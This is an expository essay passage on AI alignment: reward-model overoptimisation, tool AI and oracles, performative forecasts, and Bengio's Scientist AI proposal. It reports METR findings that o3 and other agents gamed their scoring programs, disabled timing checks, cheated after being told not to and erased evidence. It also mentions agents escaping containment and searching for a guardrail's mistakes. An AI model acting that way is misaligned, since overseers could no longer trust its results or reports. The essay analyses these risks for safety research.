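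Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They selected from up to 8,192 answers per request and recorded the highest gold score reached at any level of selection. This peak rose slowly with the number of comparisons, much as the formula predicts. For the smallest proxy, the data can't distinguish the square root of ln M from plain ln M, but they clearly rule out growth in proportion to M. The pattern also held when random noise changed a third of the labels. As in the 2022 experiments, a network replaced the human judges, so neither study shows how quickly real human approval would fall.

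The usual remedy is to penalise distance from the original model, as in the restrained chess search. This limits how far the search goes but doesn't correct the reward model's errors. Aouad and colleagues' formula implies that collecting more comparisons corrects them slowly.

A reward model can become part of an agent with very little code. Best-of-N needs only a text generator, a loop and a rule to keep the highest-scoring output. Longer training can build the preference for high scores into another model. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) used a 4-billion-parameter judge to supply the reward for training a 30-billion-parameter model to propose research ideas. Three other language models then decided by majority vote whether its ideas had improved. Bao and colleagues found a correlation of at most 0.35 between scientists' ratings and those of the language models that they tested, so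 winning such a vote is weak evidence that scientists would prefer the new ideas.

Overoptimisation also matters for a guardrail that only blocks actions. The guardrail's average accuracy is a fair guide to the risk if an agent generates one plan for it to check, but a less reliable one if the agent keeps revising its plans until one passes, because the agent is then searching for the guardrail's mistakes.

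### Agents that act against intent they can report

In these experiments, the score did not match what people wanted. An agent may also be able to tell what people want and still do something else. Older AI systems that gamed a score usually did so without knowing what people wanted. For instance, a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners collected points in an unintended way, but it had no concept of a race or of what its designers intended.

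That explanation doesn't fit the behaviour in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR gave OpenAI's model o3 programming and research tasks that a program would score. One task was to write fast code for a graphics chip. o3's solution instead searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled the mechanism for measuring the true running time. On another task, o3 replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success.

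After o3 produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. But on some other tasks it consistently said its shortcut was what the user wanted, so not every case shows an agent knowingly going against its instructions.

The o3 model cheated much more often on some tasks than on others. METR found cheating in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large collection of mostly software tasks, and in every run of one task from RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research problems. Across all of RE-Bench, cheating was over 43 times as common as on HCAST, perhaps because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. METR's detection methods were crude and may have missed some cases.

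One possible explanation is that o3 could identify the user's intention when asked but didn't consider it while working, as GPT-4o seemed to overlook what Mary knew about the mouldy crisps. A reminder should then have helped, but o3 still planned to cheat in most runs when METR added instructions to solve the task in the intended way or not to cheat. Its written reasoning during tasks also discussed the cheating strategies. o3 may also have treated the tasks as puzzles where tricks are allowed. But it still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt said the work would help scientists with real research, though METR cautions that o3 may have recognised this scenario as artificial too.

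METR attributes the cheating to reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever gets a high score, as cheating often does. Human testers, who were paid more for better scores, almost never cheated in comparable ways, although METR notes that they had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

*Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* also found that o3 gamed its tasks far more than four other models did, often after being told not to. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested frontier models in eight settings, some unrelated to programming. Every model exploited loopholes, Grok 4 most often.

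Models that the public can't use have behaved similarly. The news site Futurism describes a 2026 METR study in which an internal OpenAI model was supposed to use particular software for a task. It did the task another way and added code to erase the evidence. An Anthropic agent exploited a loophole after being explicitly told not to cheat or use workarounds. These cases probably come from the risk assessment summarised in METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for that assessment. According to Futurism, METR's researchers saw no reason for alarm yet, partly because they doubted that the models could hide such behaviour on a large scale.

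These agents show that an agent can read intent correctly without being guided by it, but not whether reading intent requires agency. That makes a separate judge attractive, since o3's own "no" would have been enough to reject its plan. METR considers having one model label another's attempts as cheating and training against those labels, but the agent may then learn to cheat in ways the judge misses. METR would rather use the judge to find a loophole and then fix the scoring program, so that the agent isn't rewarded for fooling the judge.

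### Does a grasp of human values make alignment easier?

The cheating models are relevant to Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. Barnett thinks that Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and his MIRI colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger used to treat alignment as two hard problems. The first was to specify a function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, and the second was to make an AI system care about maximising that function. Barnett argues that GPT-4 largely solved the first, so the three should now think alignment is easier than they did.

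Some of Barnett's best evidence comes from Soares. In a 2017 talk, Soares described the story of Mickey Mouse, whose enchanted broom fills a cauldron as ordered and then floods the room, as a fairly realistic picture of AI. A year earlier, Soares had written that "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task." Barnett considers "extracting" the important word, because a system that understands people might give deceptive answers or withhold information, whereas GPT-4 gives its judgements in plain text when asked.

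Barnett concedes a good deal:

- MIRI's researchers never thought that an advanced AI would fail to understand human values.
- They always regarded making it care about those values as a further difficulty.
- GPT-4's answers don't show that it cares about maximising human value.
- The problem of specifying values was not completely solved in 2023.

The other side's concessions are narrower. Bensinger admits that language ability arrived earlier than he and Yudkowsky expected, and that this changes some of their models of AI. Soares grants that one possible argument for pessimism, that humanity would be completely foreign to an AI, doesn't apply to language models. But he doesn't recall people making that argument, and says the hard part was always making the system care. Yudkowsky grants only that a capable system can predict what people approve of, which he says he had always believed. None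 of the three grants that alignment has turned out easier as a result.

Their side's main argument is that training corrects beliefs much more reliably than preferences. A system with false beliefs about people predicts them badly, so training on predictions tends to remove the error. Bad preferences may not worsen its predictions about people or anything else, so the same training may leave them in place. On this view, the complexity of human values still matters even if a model has learned what those values are, because it makes the right preferences harder to instill.

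Barnett replies that an explicit function changes the task, since one could in principle connect it to a system that maximises whatever function it receives. Gao and colleagues did this on a small scale, and their overoptimisation results count against Barnett, because proxies that predicted preferences well became poor guides under strong selection. Barnett also calls the demand for a better-than-human standard unreasonable and stricter than the one in MIRI's own essays. That may be a fair point about the essays, but it doesn't make the function safe to maximise, because a strong enough search could find outcomes that an ordinary person would approve of by mistake.

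A year after the essay, Barnett called its wording careless and restated the point as a claim about behaviour, that language models usually do what users mean and do not follow instructions to the rigid and disastrous extremes imagined in older thought experiments. METR's figure of 0.7% for most of its tasks is compatible with "usually". The RE-Bench task on which o3 cheated every time is harder to reconcile with the claim, though o3 ignored the instruction to pursue the score rather than following it too literally. It could still report that the user wanted something else. This supports both Barnett's claim that a model's knowledge of what people want can be put into words and MIRI's claim that such knowledge need not control what the model does.

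## A question-answering system asked for plans and forecasts

OpenAI's o3 could report what a user wanted and then do something else. One way to avoid that problem is to build a system that only answers questions, which alignment researchers call an oracle, and leave all action to people. But even an oracle that understands people well might be dangerous. People may carry out its plans without foreseeing the effects, and its forecasts may change the events they describe.

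### Tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, the organisation now called MIRI. One objection, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores many routes for distance and traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change a setting and get another. The program has no goal that it could advance by tricking users into taking its advice.

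In Karnofsky's description, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given their data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool displays it along with its likely results and some alternatives. Programmers can nearly always separate the calculating from the acting and leave the acting out. If the tool needs more data, it can suggest collecting some and explain why.

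Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) lists four parts of the proposed program that nobody had explained how to build. One understands what the user wants, one predicts the results of actions, one finds a good action without checking every possibility, and one explains the answer. So Yudkowsky treated intent modelling as a component that a tool would need as much as an agent would.

Explaining the answer is harder than it looks. Anyone can check a route on a map, but a chess computer's full reason for recommending a pawn move is a tree of billions of positions. If an oracle recommends a protein that cures cancer, people may not even be able to confirm how the protein folds. The program could choose the explanation that gives the user the most accurate beliefs, but then it would be selecting its words for their effect on the reader. In an example Yudkowsky repeats from a commenter,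 a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program answers that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient commits suicide, which makes the prediction correct and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

This is a good objection to a program that scores its explanations by their effect on the user. Karnofsky's tool doesn't score its display, and Google Maps draws a route the same way regardless of what the driver does next. But a fixed display is enough only when people can understand and check the answer, so the proposal works better for a driving route than for a new drug.

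### The danger in a plan

In September 2021 Yudkowsky debated a similar proposal with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, in online conversations that MIRI later published. Ngo thought that AI could come to understand the world much better than people do while being much less of an agent. Yudkowsky's replies amount to roughly this argument:

1. The plans that matter most would achieve something very hard, and nearly all possible plans for doing it would fail.
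2. A plan that works has to get around obstacles, and its steps mustn't undo one another.
3. To find such a plan, a system has to search for actions that lead to the desired result.
4. A strong search finds whatever leads to that result, which may include steps that people would reject if they understood them.
5. The plan is just as dangerous if people carry it out themselves.
6. The first systems able to produce such plans will probably be able to do other dangerous things too, unless their builders know how to prevent it.

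Nate Soares, who moderated, illustrated the second premise with a plan that trades five oranges for two apples and then trades the two apples for four oranges, losing one orange. A plan that avoids this kind of waste looks as if it serves one consistent preference, whether or not its source has any preferences.

For the fifth premise, Yudkowsky compared a system that sends a DNA sequence straight to a laboratory with one whose users retype the sequence into an email. The extra step adds no obvious safety if the users can't tell what the sequence does. Yudkowsky also imagined a mindless time machine that outputs whatever actions will lead to more paperclips. Like the Outcome Pump that threw someone's mother out of a burning building, it would be dangerous because it selects outcomes so effectively.

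The last premise rests on an analogy. It would be strange if a system trained to drive red cars very well couldn't drive blue ones, because the two skills have so much in common. Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of solving hard problems and outwitting people. He allows that somebody with enough understanding could build a system that solves hard problems without being able to outwit people, but he doubts that anyone will learn how in time.

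Most of this argument doesn't depend on the agency step. If a plan from a mindless time machine is as dangerous as one from an agent, the danger can't come from the planner's own goals, so an oracle with no goals could still give someone a disastrous plan.

One of Ngo's replies was that working out how to achieve a goal differs from choosing what to say to achieve it. For instance, a system might describe the best plan for an imaginary situation without trying to bring anything about. Yudkowsky accepted that this could be somewhat safer. But if someone gives the system the real situation in place of an imaginary one, it produces a plan for the real world, with no change to its internals.

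Ngo also expected that an AI could far surpass people at proving theorems without having goals about the world. Yudkowsky agreed that this looked much easier to make safe than other kinds of powerful AI. He said something similar about a system that only analyses data it had no part in collecting, since analysing a finished experiment may not require the planning that designing one does. But he knew of no proof or data analysis that would prevent more dangerous AI from causing a catastrophe.

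They disagreed more about what evolution shows. Ngo argued that humans combine intelligence with a desire for power because evolution selected for both, while training on mathematics or science selects much less for power. Yudkowsky replied that evolution never selected people for building nuclear reactors, and that they gained that ability as a by-product of making hand axes and outwitting one another.

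The history of language models since then partly supports each of them. Models could understand people well years before they could work alone for a day, as Ngo's view would suggest. But developers then turned the same models into capable agents with further training, so models with the first ability did not need much more to gain the second.

### Which tasks are hard enough?

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* recounts a later conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth about why this argument so often fails to persuade. Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most plans near the top involve gathering money, equipment and influence. Most ways of doing that conflict with what people value, because human values are complicated and a plan can succeed without respecting them. These harmful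 plans are near the top of the list before any agent chooses from it. A careful researcher could ask an oracle for plans and reject the harmful ones, but might have to read a huge number before finding a good one, and might not recognise all the bad ones.

Ngo replied by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks. The argument has the same form when the task is beating a grandmaster at chess, which programs already do safely. Ngo was willing to accept the argument when the task was taking over the galaxy. Between these extremes, Ngo listed writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and solving alignment. If the argument fails for the easiest task and holds for the hardest, it needs a further premise about where the danger begins.

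One commenter suggested that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how much it involves the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is very hard but involves almost nothing outside mathematics, while founding a company means competing with other people. Ngo asked why the danger should begin at a particular level of difficulty instead of at half or ten times that level. Another commenter argued that even chess is unsafe, since a powerful enough optimiser might drug its grandmaster opponent. Ngo answered that the useful question is whether people can build a system that does the task safely.

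Wentworth's list also assumes a search that considers every possible plan and ranks them only by their chance of success. A base model asked for a plan would mostly produce plans like those people have written, few of which involve seizing power. That would make its plans safer, but less likely to succeed where people have failed. Reinforcement learning that rewards successful plans would move the model closer to the search Wentworth describes.

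### Asking only what someone meant

Suppose the household robot passes the host's order to an oracle and asks only what she meant. The oracle answers that she wants the table ready for her guests and the presents kept safe. Most of the argument about plans doesn't apply to this answer, because an interpretation is good if it matches what the host had in mind when she spoke, whatever happens afterwards. By contrast, finding a good plan to cure cancer means comparing actions by whether they would lead to a cure.

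The oracle may still need to search, but only for the explanation that best fits her words and the situation. Ngo gave the brain's visual cortex as an example of impressive cognition that recognises patterns without searching for high-scoring results. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but pointed out that no animal consists only of a visual cortex. He added that later stages of human perception probably do search for hypotheses that explain what the eyes see.

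The planning ability of the person who gave an order also limits how hard the order is to interpret. If a general orders a retreat to lure the enemy into a valley, the oracle may have to reconstruct that plan, but it doesn't have to find a better one. Interpreting human orders therefore never requires the superhuman plans that worry Yudkowsky.

A small change to the question can remove this limit. If the robot asks what the host would want if she knew everything the oracle knows, the oracle has to predict her reaction to facts she has never considered. If the robot asks how to get her what she wants, it is asking for a plan. Planning how to clear a table is easy, but if she wants two feuding relatives reconciled before dinner, a plan that works might include lying to both.

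The analogy with cars is still relevant to an oracle that only interprets, because the knowledge that lets it understand the host would also help a planner manipulate her. In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky said that modelling human psychology in great detail is more dangerous work for a superintelligence than designing microscopic machines. This is a good reason to be careful about who can connect a planner to a strong intent model, but little reason to think that the intent model must have goals of its own.

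### Forecasts that come true because people believe them

An oracle that never proposes a plan can influence people through its predictions. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also prevent the outcome it predicts. If enough drivers take another road after a traffic warning, the predicted congestion may not occur.

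Suppose an oracle publishes the probability that customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. If the forecast is below 0.5, most customers stay calm and the true chance of a run is 0.3. If the forecast is 0.5 or higher, they panic and the true chance is 0.98. A forecast of either 0.3 or 0.98 would therefore be accurate.

The logarithmic score used for Centaur treats these two accurate forecasts very differently. The expected losses are:

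forecast of 0.3: −0.3 × ln(0.3) − 0.7 × ln(0.7) = 0.61

forecast of 0.98: −0.98 × ln(0.98) − 0.02 × ln(0.02) = 0.10

The forecast of 0.98 scores much better because it makes the outcome nearly certain and therefore easier to predict. If developers select oracles by their accuracy after publication, they favour the one that causes the bank run.

Selecting for a high score can also make forecasts inaccurate. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank where the chance of a run rises smoothly with the forecast. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are accurate because each produces a run with that probability. But the forecast with the highest expected logarithmic score is about 0.97, which produces a run with a probability of about 0.94. The oracle's score rises more from making the run more likely than it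 falls from the exaggeration.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast between 0 and 1 is almost never accurate. In their simulations of simple made-up worlds, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

If there are only two possible outcomes and the forecast has limited influence on them, a better scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to accurate. But the rule has to penalise the same error far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, and it may still favour one accurate forecast over another. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can guarantee this degree of accuracy when there are three or more outcomes.

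Accuracy alone doesn't make a forecast desirable. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence people, but also shows that the resulting predictions are often undesirable. For example, a forecast of 0.98 would be bad for the bank's customers even if it were accurate.

### Which training rewards influence

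Whether an oracle faces this pressure depends on how its developers use the outcomes. The table applies four set-ups to the bank in the first example, where the true chance of a run is either 0.3 or 0.98.

| Set-up | Likely forecast | Rewards causing a run? |
|---|---|---|
| Training once on past banks whose customers saw no forecast | The usual rate without a forecast | No |
| Retraining after each outcome, treating the outcome as given | 0.3 or 0.98, depending on the first forecast | No |
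| Reinforcement learning on the score after publication | 0.98 | Yes |
| Publishing forecasts from several oracles and keeping the most accurate oracle | 0.98 | Yes |

Retraining does not compare a world with a run to a world without one. If the first forecast is 0.4, runs happen 30% of the time, and retraining moves the forecast to 0.3. If the first forecast is 0.6, runs happen 98% of the time, and the forecast moves to 0.98. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable forecast if the scoring is suitable and small changes in the model have only small effects on the world; otherwise, it may never settle.

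Oesterheld and colleagues consider this kind of training safer, because the choice between accurate forecasts then depends on accidents such as the starting point rather than on a goal. Customers could still be unlucky, since an oracle that started at 0.6 would cause runs even though nothing had rewarded it for causing them.

An oracle might also reach a self-fulfilling forecast by reasoning, without retraining. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes a predictor that simulates a world containing another predictor, which simulates a world containing another, and so on. Each layer takes account of the forecast in the layer below, so the result moves towards a self-fulfilling forecast. The predictor doesn't need to identify itself as one of these predictors.

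Keeping the most accurate of several oracles is an ordinary business decision, and the people who make it may not realise that they are rewarding oracles for influencing the outcomes they predict. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike demonstrated this effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), using simulated content recommenders trained to predict what users would choose. When they added an outer process that repeatedly copied the most successful recommenders, the recommenders gained accuracy partly by changing their users. Consequence-invariant training, as Bengio and colleagues define it, would exclude that outer process.

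### Hiding the forecast

Another remedy is to score an oracle only on forecasts that nobody reads. Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, proposed this in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) and called it a counterfactual oracle. Suppose a random device hides 1% of the bank forecasts, and the developers score only those, by comparing them with what later happens. The oracle can't improve its score by frightening customers, because customers never see the scored forecasts.

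This makes training slow. Out of 1,000 forecasts, only about ten produce a score, and in those ten cases people have to manage without the oracle's help. The method also works only if people can find out the right answer without the oracle, so it can't train an oracle on problems that nobody else can solve.

Another drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast. If rumours have already raised the chance of a run to 0.6, the oracle will forecast 0.6, and publishing that number then raises the chance to 0.98. Publishing a forecast can therefore still cause a run, even though the method removes the oracle's reward for causing one.

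### Predicting users by changing them

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) states that performative prediction occurs whenever a model's prediction concerns people. That seems too strong, since a forecast that nobody sees or acts on can't influence anyone. But an assistant usually shows users its guess about what they want, or acts on it, so the guess can often influence them.

Suppose an email program suggests how the host might finish a sentence. She was going to write something warmer but accepts the suggestion to save time, and the program counts this as a correct prediction. After a year her emails may sound like the suggestions, which would make them easier to predict.

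A system can improve its score considerably by changing the behaviour it predicts. If a user chooses equally often between two kinds of video, even a perfect predictor has an average loss of 0.69. If the feed changes the user's tastes so that one kind gets 95% of the choices, the loss falls to 0.20. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, note that when predictions influence outcomes, a system can do well either by learning existing patterns or by steering people towards behaviour that fits its predictions. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes the related risk that an oracle's answers might lead users to ask easier and less useful questions.

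There is experimental evidence that people move towards the predictions they see. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2003), Dan Cosley and colleagues asked users of the film site MovieLens to re-rate films while the site displayed a predicted rating, which was sometimes deliberately too high or too low. The users' ratings shifted towards the prediction even when it was wrong. However, a change in someone's rating is a much smaller effect than a change in their taste in films, and the users could tell that the altered predictions were less accurate.

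Simulations suggest that a recommender could learn to exploit larger changes. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2022) studied recommenders trained for long-term engagement, which rewards them for shifting users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. They found that penalising shifts beyond those considered safe could prevent manipulation and still produce engagement. But they had to program the simulated users' preferences to respond to recommendations, so the results don't show how easily real preferences change.

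A large experiment on real users found less influence than these simulations might suggest. Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the usual ranking of posts with a newest-first feed for some users of Facebook and Instagram (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). Those users spent less time on the sites, but after three months their political attitudes hadn't measurably changed. Three months is short, and political opinions may be harder to shift than tastes in music or video. The experiment also didn't test whether the ranked feed had made its users more predictable, which is the most direct form of the worry and still lacks evidence from a working recommender.

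Armstrong's method should be easier to use for intent than for bank runs, because the host can usually say what she wants. In a small random share of cases, the system could record its guess, keep it hidden and ask her. Developers would then train the system only on those answers. This removes the reward for influencing her through a guess she reads, but not the reward for lasting influence. If earlier suggestions have changed how she writes or what she likes, the system will also find it easier to predict her answers when its guess is hidden, so developers would also need to compare her with people who had never used the system.

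## Scientist AI, a proposed predictor without goals

Hiding an oracle's guesses from the people it predicts removes one reward for influencing them. Scientist AI is a plan to remove every such reward from a predictor's training. LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025, is developing it. Bengio and colleagues described the idea without equations in 2025 and added definitions and a safety theorem for its central component, the Predictor, in July 2026.

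In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe the aim as a highly intelligent system with a limited range of actions and as little goal-directedness as possible. Bengio is concerned about goals that nobody chose. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he describes agents that escaped their containment in 2026 to cheat on tasks, and others that worked together towards goals nobody had specified.

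### How a wish becomes evidence

Suppose the host emails a friend who is helping with the party, "I want everyone here by eight, whatever it takes." Training a base model on this sentence makes it more likely to produce similar sentences and the demands that tend to follow them. If a scaffold lets the model write to the guests, its emails may be pushy or dishonest, because it has learned to write like someone who badly wants something.

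Scientist AI would train on a different sentence: "On 5 June, in an email to a friend, the host wrote: 'I want everyone here by eight, whatever it takes.'" The new sentence is true whether or not the host meant what she wrote. Bengio and colleagues call this rewriting contextualisation. They reserve the plain form, "x is true", for direct measurements, the results of running code and proven statements. Nearly everything else enters the data as a record of what somebody said, with the source and date.

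The Predictor takes a statement and outputs the probability that it is true. To learn from the host's email, it needs candidates for the facts behind it, and a second trained model, the Explainer, proposes them. When a record contains a claim, the Explainer must include the claim itself among the candidates. The Predictor then gives each one a probability, perhaps like this:

| Possible fact behind the email | Probability |
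|---|---|
| The host wants everyone there by eight | 0.97 |
| She has planned something for shortly after eight | 0.60 |
| She would approve of lying to a guest to get them there | 0.02 |

The wish is now a statement about the host, and the Predictor treats it as it would a statement about her height. It may have learned that people who write "whatever it takes" rarely mean it literally, and a helper needs to understand such subtle intent. But its training never favoured an output because it would get guests to the door by eight.

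The Explainer also helps with new questions. Suppose someone asks whether the host would mind a guest arriving at half past eight. The Predictor might put the probability at 0.9 if she has planned something for shortly after eight and at 0.4 if she hasn't. Weighting these by the 0.60 in the table gives 0.70. Fornasiere and colleagues, who call the Explainer a generator, don't require it to be neutral, because a misleading suggestion should do little harm if the Predictor gives it a low probability.

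Contextualisation should also make the Predictor less vulnerable to repetition. If people filled the internet with claims that the Earth is flat, a language model trained on them would become more likely to generate the same claim. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that in contextualised data, those claims would mainly be evidence about the people who wrote them.

The Predictor may not learn the difference between what the host wants and what people would say she wants. The data don't include her wishes as plain facts, because nobody can observe them. Bengio and colleagues argue that one underlying fact can explain many records, such as her email, her reminders and her annoyance at latecomers, so a network that represents the fact will fit the data more simply. They present this as an assumption that experiments should test.

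There is reason to doubt the assumption for wishes. Bengio and colleagues suggest building a preference for short explanations into the Predictor's starting beliefs, but Armstrong and Mindermann found that such a preference doesn't help identify what a person wants. The best hope is probably that the Predictor could learn what "wants" ordinarily means from the many descriptions in its data of people's motives, written by other people.

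### What the scaffold releases

The Predictor doesn't decide what happens to its numbers. A scaffold does that, after asking the Predictor whether releasing an answer would be dangerous. This check is the guardrail:

increase in risk = logit(probability of harm if released) − logit(probability of harm if withheld)

Here logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. If the increase reaches a threshold, the scaffold withholds the answer.

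LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55% and estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause serious harm. If the chance of harm without an answer is 1%, the log-odds of harm rise by 3.75. With a threshold of 1, the system would withhold the prediction. Using log-odds makes the check sensitive to rare disasters, since a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as 2.3, while a rise from 50% to 51% counts as 0.04.

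Answers that individually pass the guardrail can still create a large risk together. A hundred answers that each raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.05 would all pass, but if their effects add up, they would raise the risk from 0.1% to about 13%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem. To argue that the system is safe, they have to assume that the guardrail would keep the total risk within a set limit if the Predictor were ideal.

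### Training that ignores consequences

Consequence-invariant training rules out several ordinary practices:

- Developers can't reward a Predictor for what happened after it gave an answer, or for what they expect to happen.
- They can't choose between saved versions of it by how well their forecasts turned out after release.
- They can't feed the results of its answers back into the training run that is still shaping it.

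The Predictor can still learn to answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers. Developers can also record what happened after a release and add those records to the data for a later Predictor.

An accurate Predictor could still steer events. Bengio and colleagues describe a number that moves up or down by 1 at each step, and forecasts that influence it. If the Predictor publishes a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 for a move up, that becomes the true probability. A Predictor with the goal of bringing the number to 10 could publish 3/4 whenever the number was below 10 and 1/4 whenever it was above. The number would drift to 10, and every forecast would be accurate.

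Their formal definition of consequence-invariance excludes this Predictor by symmetry. If nothing known beforehand distinguishes up from down, swapping them should swap the forecasts. A Predictor that gives a move up a probability of 3/4 when the number is at 5 must therefore give it 1/4 when the number is at −5. The steering Predictor gives 3/4 in both places, so it violates the condition. However, Bengio and colleagues point out that a Predictor that always pulls the number back towards 0 passes, because it treats up and down alike.

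Bengio and colleagues require this symmetry of the training process, not of every Predictor it produces, because a half-trained network will make lopsided errors by accident. They admit that the symmetry is hard to check from a system's behaviour. Their theorem covers a single Predictor, so it doesn't address what happens between training runs. If a company redesigned its next Predictor because the last one's forecasts had sold well, it would again be selecting for consequences, though more slowly.

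### A bound with two unmeasured terms

Training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues first choose a harm, such as the system escaping human oversight. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. Their theorem is:

probability of getting a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

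Both terms depend on sorting Predictors into bands by training loss, which measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the ideal ones. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase the share of dangerous Predictors within a band.

Suppose at most one random Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times as common. The probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is then at most one in a million. If training could make them a million times as common, the limit would rise to one in a thousand.

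Nobody has measured either number, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could refute a claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but finding none would not confirm the claim. The proof is only a few lines long, so the safety case depends almost entirely on the reasons for expecting both numbers to be small.

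The main reason to expect a small R_shell is that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The guardrail might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 healthy users before the chatbot's gradual influence seriously harmed them all. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share of Predictors that make all 10,000 is 10 to the power of −20,000.

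That tiny figure comes almost entirely from treating the mistakes as independent. A single flaw, such as underestimating harm that builds up slowly, could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If one Predictor in a hundred had that flaw, the share of dangerous Predictors would also be one in a hundred. Bengio and colleagues offer the calculation only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. They also note that dangerous Predictors might not be rare if the relevant errors hardly affected the training loss. The argument seems stronger for harms that need many unrelated errors than for harms that a single flaw could allow.

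### Inner optimisers

An inner optimiser is a part of a trained network that searches for ways to achieve a goal other than what the training rewarded. A predictor might develop one from the planning it needs to forecast people who plan.

Bengio and colleagues argue that danger could arise only partway through training. A randomly initialised network is very unlikely to have coherent goals, and a perfectly trained Predictor would give the ideal probabilities, which depend only on the data and the starting beliefs. To cause serious harm between these two points, an inner optimiser would have to underestimate risk in a coordinated way across many questions. Those errors would raise the training loss, and training would not reward them for their effects.

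This is an advantage over reinforcement learning, because a hidden goal would not itself improve the Predictor's predictions. But a hidden goal might develop alongside something that does. If networks with a general planning routine learn to predict people fastest, and such networks also acquire goals more often, training could make dangerous Predictors much more common. That would make C_bad large, though no experiment has tested how large.

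An inner optimiser might also be honest on the questions used in training and dishonest on others. In the mathematics, the training loss is an average over all the questions that could be used in training, so dishonesty on any of them raises the loss. In practice, a training run can include only a sample. Bengio and colleagues require a fair share of the training questions to be about safety, but this helps only if those questions resemble the ones that matter later.

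For readers who doubt that C_bad is small, Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result that doesn't depend on it. With ever more computing power, the Predictor should approach the ideal answers, and it would then be as safe as an ideal Predictor behind the same guardrail. This result establishes nothing definite about a Predictor trained with a realistic amount of computing power.

LessWrong user Raymond D raised a related objection to the 2025 proposal. Several models of the world may fit the data equally well but give different answers to our questions, and a superintelligent system might choose between them without anyone noticing. Under the 2026 definitions, the ideal answer is an average over all possible explanations, weighted by their probability, so the system has no choice to make. A real Predictor only approximates this average, so the objection still applies to the errors in its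 approximation.

### Self-fulfilling forecasts and beliefs without words

Publishing a forecast can make it true, as in the bank example, where forecasts of 0.3 and 0.98 were each accurate once customers had read them. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between such forecasts to the scaffold. The scaffold queries the Predictor for the chance of a run if it were to publish 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and searches for numbers that would still be right after publication. If there are several, it follows a written rule that people can inspect, such as publishing the one that leads to the least harm, which in this case is 0.3.

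The scaffold is then choosing an output for its consequences, which the Predictor is trained not to do. But it does so by a rule that anyone can read and change. The method also depends on the Predictor answering these hypothetical questions accurately, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem.

Another objection is that a network may not report everything it represents internally. Researchers call the problem of extracting this knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge". Part of the reply is that anyone can ask the Predictor about a possible fact in the "x is true" form and see which facts the Explainer used to reach an answer. If the stated reasons don't support the conclusion, the probabilities are inconsistent, and training penalises the inconsistency. Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that such a system might withhold what it knows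 but wouldn't lie.

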